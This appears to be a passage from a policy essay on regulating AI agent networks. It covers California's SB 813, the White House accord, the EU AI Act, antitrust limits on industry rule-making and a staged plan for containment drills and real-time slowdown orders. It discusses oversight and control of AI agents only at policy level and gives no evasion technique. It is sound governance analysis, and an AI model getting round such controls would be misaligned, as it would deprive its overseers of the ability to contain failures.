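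Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy. The developer could still test the model before release, but later duties would have to fall on the companies that host it or run agents with it. The body would be unable to supervise someone who runs a modified copy anonymously on their own computers, but services could protect themselves by limiting traffic from agents without a valid ID.

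### What exists in late 2026

California has gone furthest towards licensing evaluators. Its governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency through working groups. But the law doesn't require companies to hire an evaluator or undergo an audit, and failure to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit done under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

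An earlier version of the law would have created a commission to publish both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no such commission. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813 lets an evaluator accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator McNerney's office, even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. A compulsory charge like NERC's could finance a common fund to pay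 evaluators, and the new body could assign them to companies.

The White House accord of 29 September commits six companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. It has no legal force, though its text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This matters for agent networks because Microsoft and Amazon run very large cloud services.

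The EU AI Act is the strongest of these arrangements. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission can approve a code, set common rules if the code is inadequate, and fine developers. Its role resembles FERC's, except that the Commission can also write the rules. But the code covers each developer's own models and gives nobody authority to coordinate different companies' agents in an emergency.

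| Arrangement | ERO function it partly supplies | Main gap for agent networks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Qualified auditors | No duty to undergo an audit |
| White House accord | Internal controls and regular meetings on standards | No enforcement, and major cloud companies are missing |
| Federal pre-release review, ordered in June 2026 | Testing | Voluntary, and covers models one at a time |
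| EU AI Act | Binding duties, public approval and fines | No real-time coordination |
| Frontier Model Forum | Cooperation between labs on safety | Most agent operators are outside it |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Common protocols | No power to make companies use them safely |

### Rivals who write rules together

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Le360, a Moroccan news site, argues in *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) that even a body created solely by the industry would need a law to protect it from accusations of forming a cartel. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development.

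Competition officials are sceptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these views, points to a 2014 federal statement on cybersecurity as a model. Under that statement, companies could usually share technical information such as threat signatures, as distinct from prices, output or strategic plans.

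By that test, common agent IDs and incident reports look fairly safe. A rule requiring notice of model updates is riskier, because it could reveal a company's release plans to its rivals. Companies should send these notices only to affected customers and the body's staff. Staged cuts in traffic are riskier still, since competitors would be agreeing to reduce output, even if only briefly. Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but the letter wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. Following a rule that a federal agency had approved under a statute would give companies a stronger defence, though not automatic immunity.

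The body should not handle agreements on the pace of AI development. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on model capability that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour (Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development ‘Limits’*). Such limits may be wise, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that pacing agreements can look like deals to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections cover them only in part. If the body handled these agreements, its ordinary safety rules would come under the same suspicion.

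Even a lawful rule can favour large companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million but 0.01% for a company with $20 billion. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies shouldn't set the rules for everyone. Registration thresholds, seats for smaller companies and an independent FTC review of competitive effects would help but not remove the problem, because the largest companies would still have the most engineers to send to drafting meetings. Gomez's objection is a good reason to reject a broad exemption or a body that the big labs control, but a weaker argument against a supervised body with a short list of technical duties.

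### Whether the rules can keep up

Standards can be slow to set even without NERC's ballots. SB 813 gives California's agency almost 16 months just to set criteria for evaluators, and AI companies may release several generations of models in that time.

However, some agent rules, such as a random delay before retrying, a common log format and a "stop" message, can remain useful when the model behind an agent changes. For urgent problems, the body could issue a temporary rule after a 14-day comment period. The rule would expire after six months unless the body adopted it through the normal process, and the FTC could suspend it at any time. A hurried rule will sometimes be wrong, so operators should first try it on a small share of their traffic if the danger allows.

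Hadfield and Clark's competing regulators might also develop automated tests faster than a committee could revise a written rule. A system with one rule-writer could get the same speed by licensing evaluators. But faster tests don't help if we don't know what to measure, which is still a problem for errors that spread between agents. Binding rules on shared services and retries should therefore come before rules that depend on estimates of that spread.

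### A plan in stages

The figures in this plan are starting points for debate.

| Stage | What happens | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary council, from 2027 | Labs, agent operators, cloud companies and outside experts agree on an incident form and run drills | Members carry 70% of agent traffic at a sample of large services, and trace nine in ten test actions to a responsible person within an hour |
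| Statute and certification | Congress gives the FTC its powers, and the FTC certifies one body | The FTC has staff who can test agents, and most board members have no current industry ties |
| Compulsory register and reports | Companies above the thresholds register and report serious incidents | Auditors trace 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen agent actions to a registered operator |
| Binding containment rules | Rules on retries take effect first, then "slow" messages and staged cuts | In ten drills in a row, a harmless test message dies out and essential services keep working |
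| Real-time orders and fines | A coordinator can order companies to slow or isolate agents | After three years, an outside review finds fewer repeats of known failures and little harm from mistaken orders |

Congress can start drafting legislation before the council passes its test, but the FTC should not certify a body that has failed the test. A sample of 1,000 actions would give the tracing result a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Auditors would have to draw the sample from the services that agents contact, because operators' records would omit unregistered agents.

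The plan asks for ten drills because a system that works only 70% of the time has a 49% chance of passing two in a row but only about a 3% chance of passing ten. The drills should vary the fault and the time of day, or operators will prepare for one familiar exercise.

Each stage also needs a deadline. If the council has not passed its test by the end of 2028, the FTC should invite other applicants or, if none is suitable, write the first rules itself. The power to give real-time orders should lapse after five years unless Congress renews it, since a coordinator that often stops harmless agents could do more damage than the failures it prevents.
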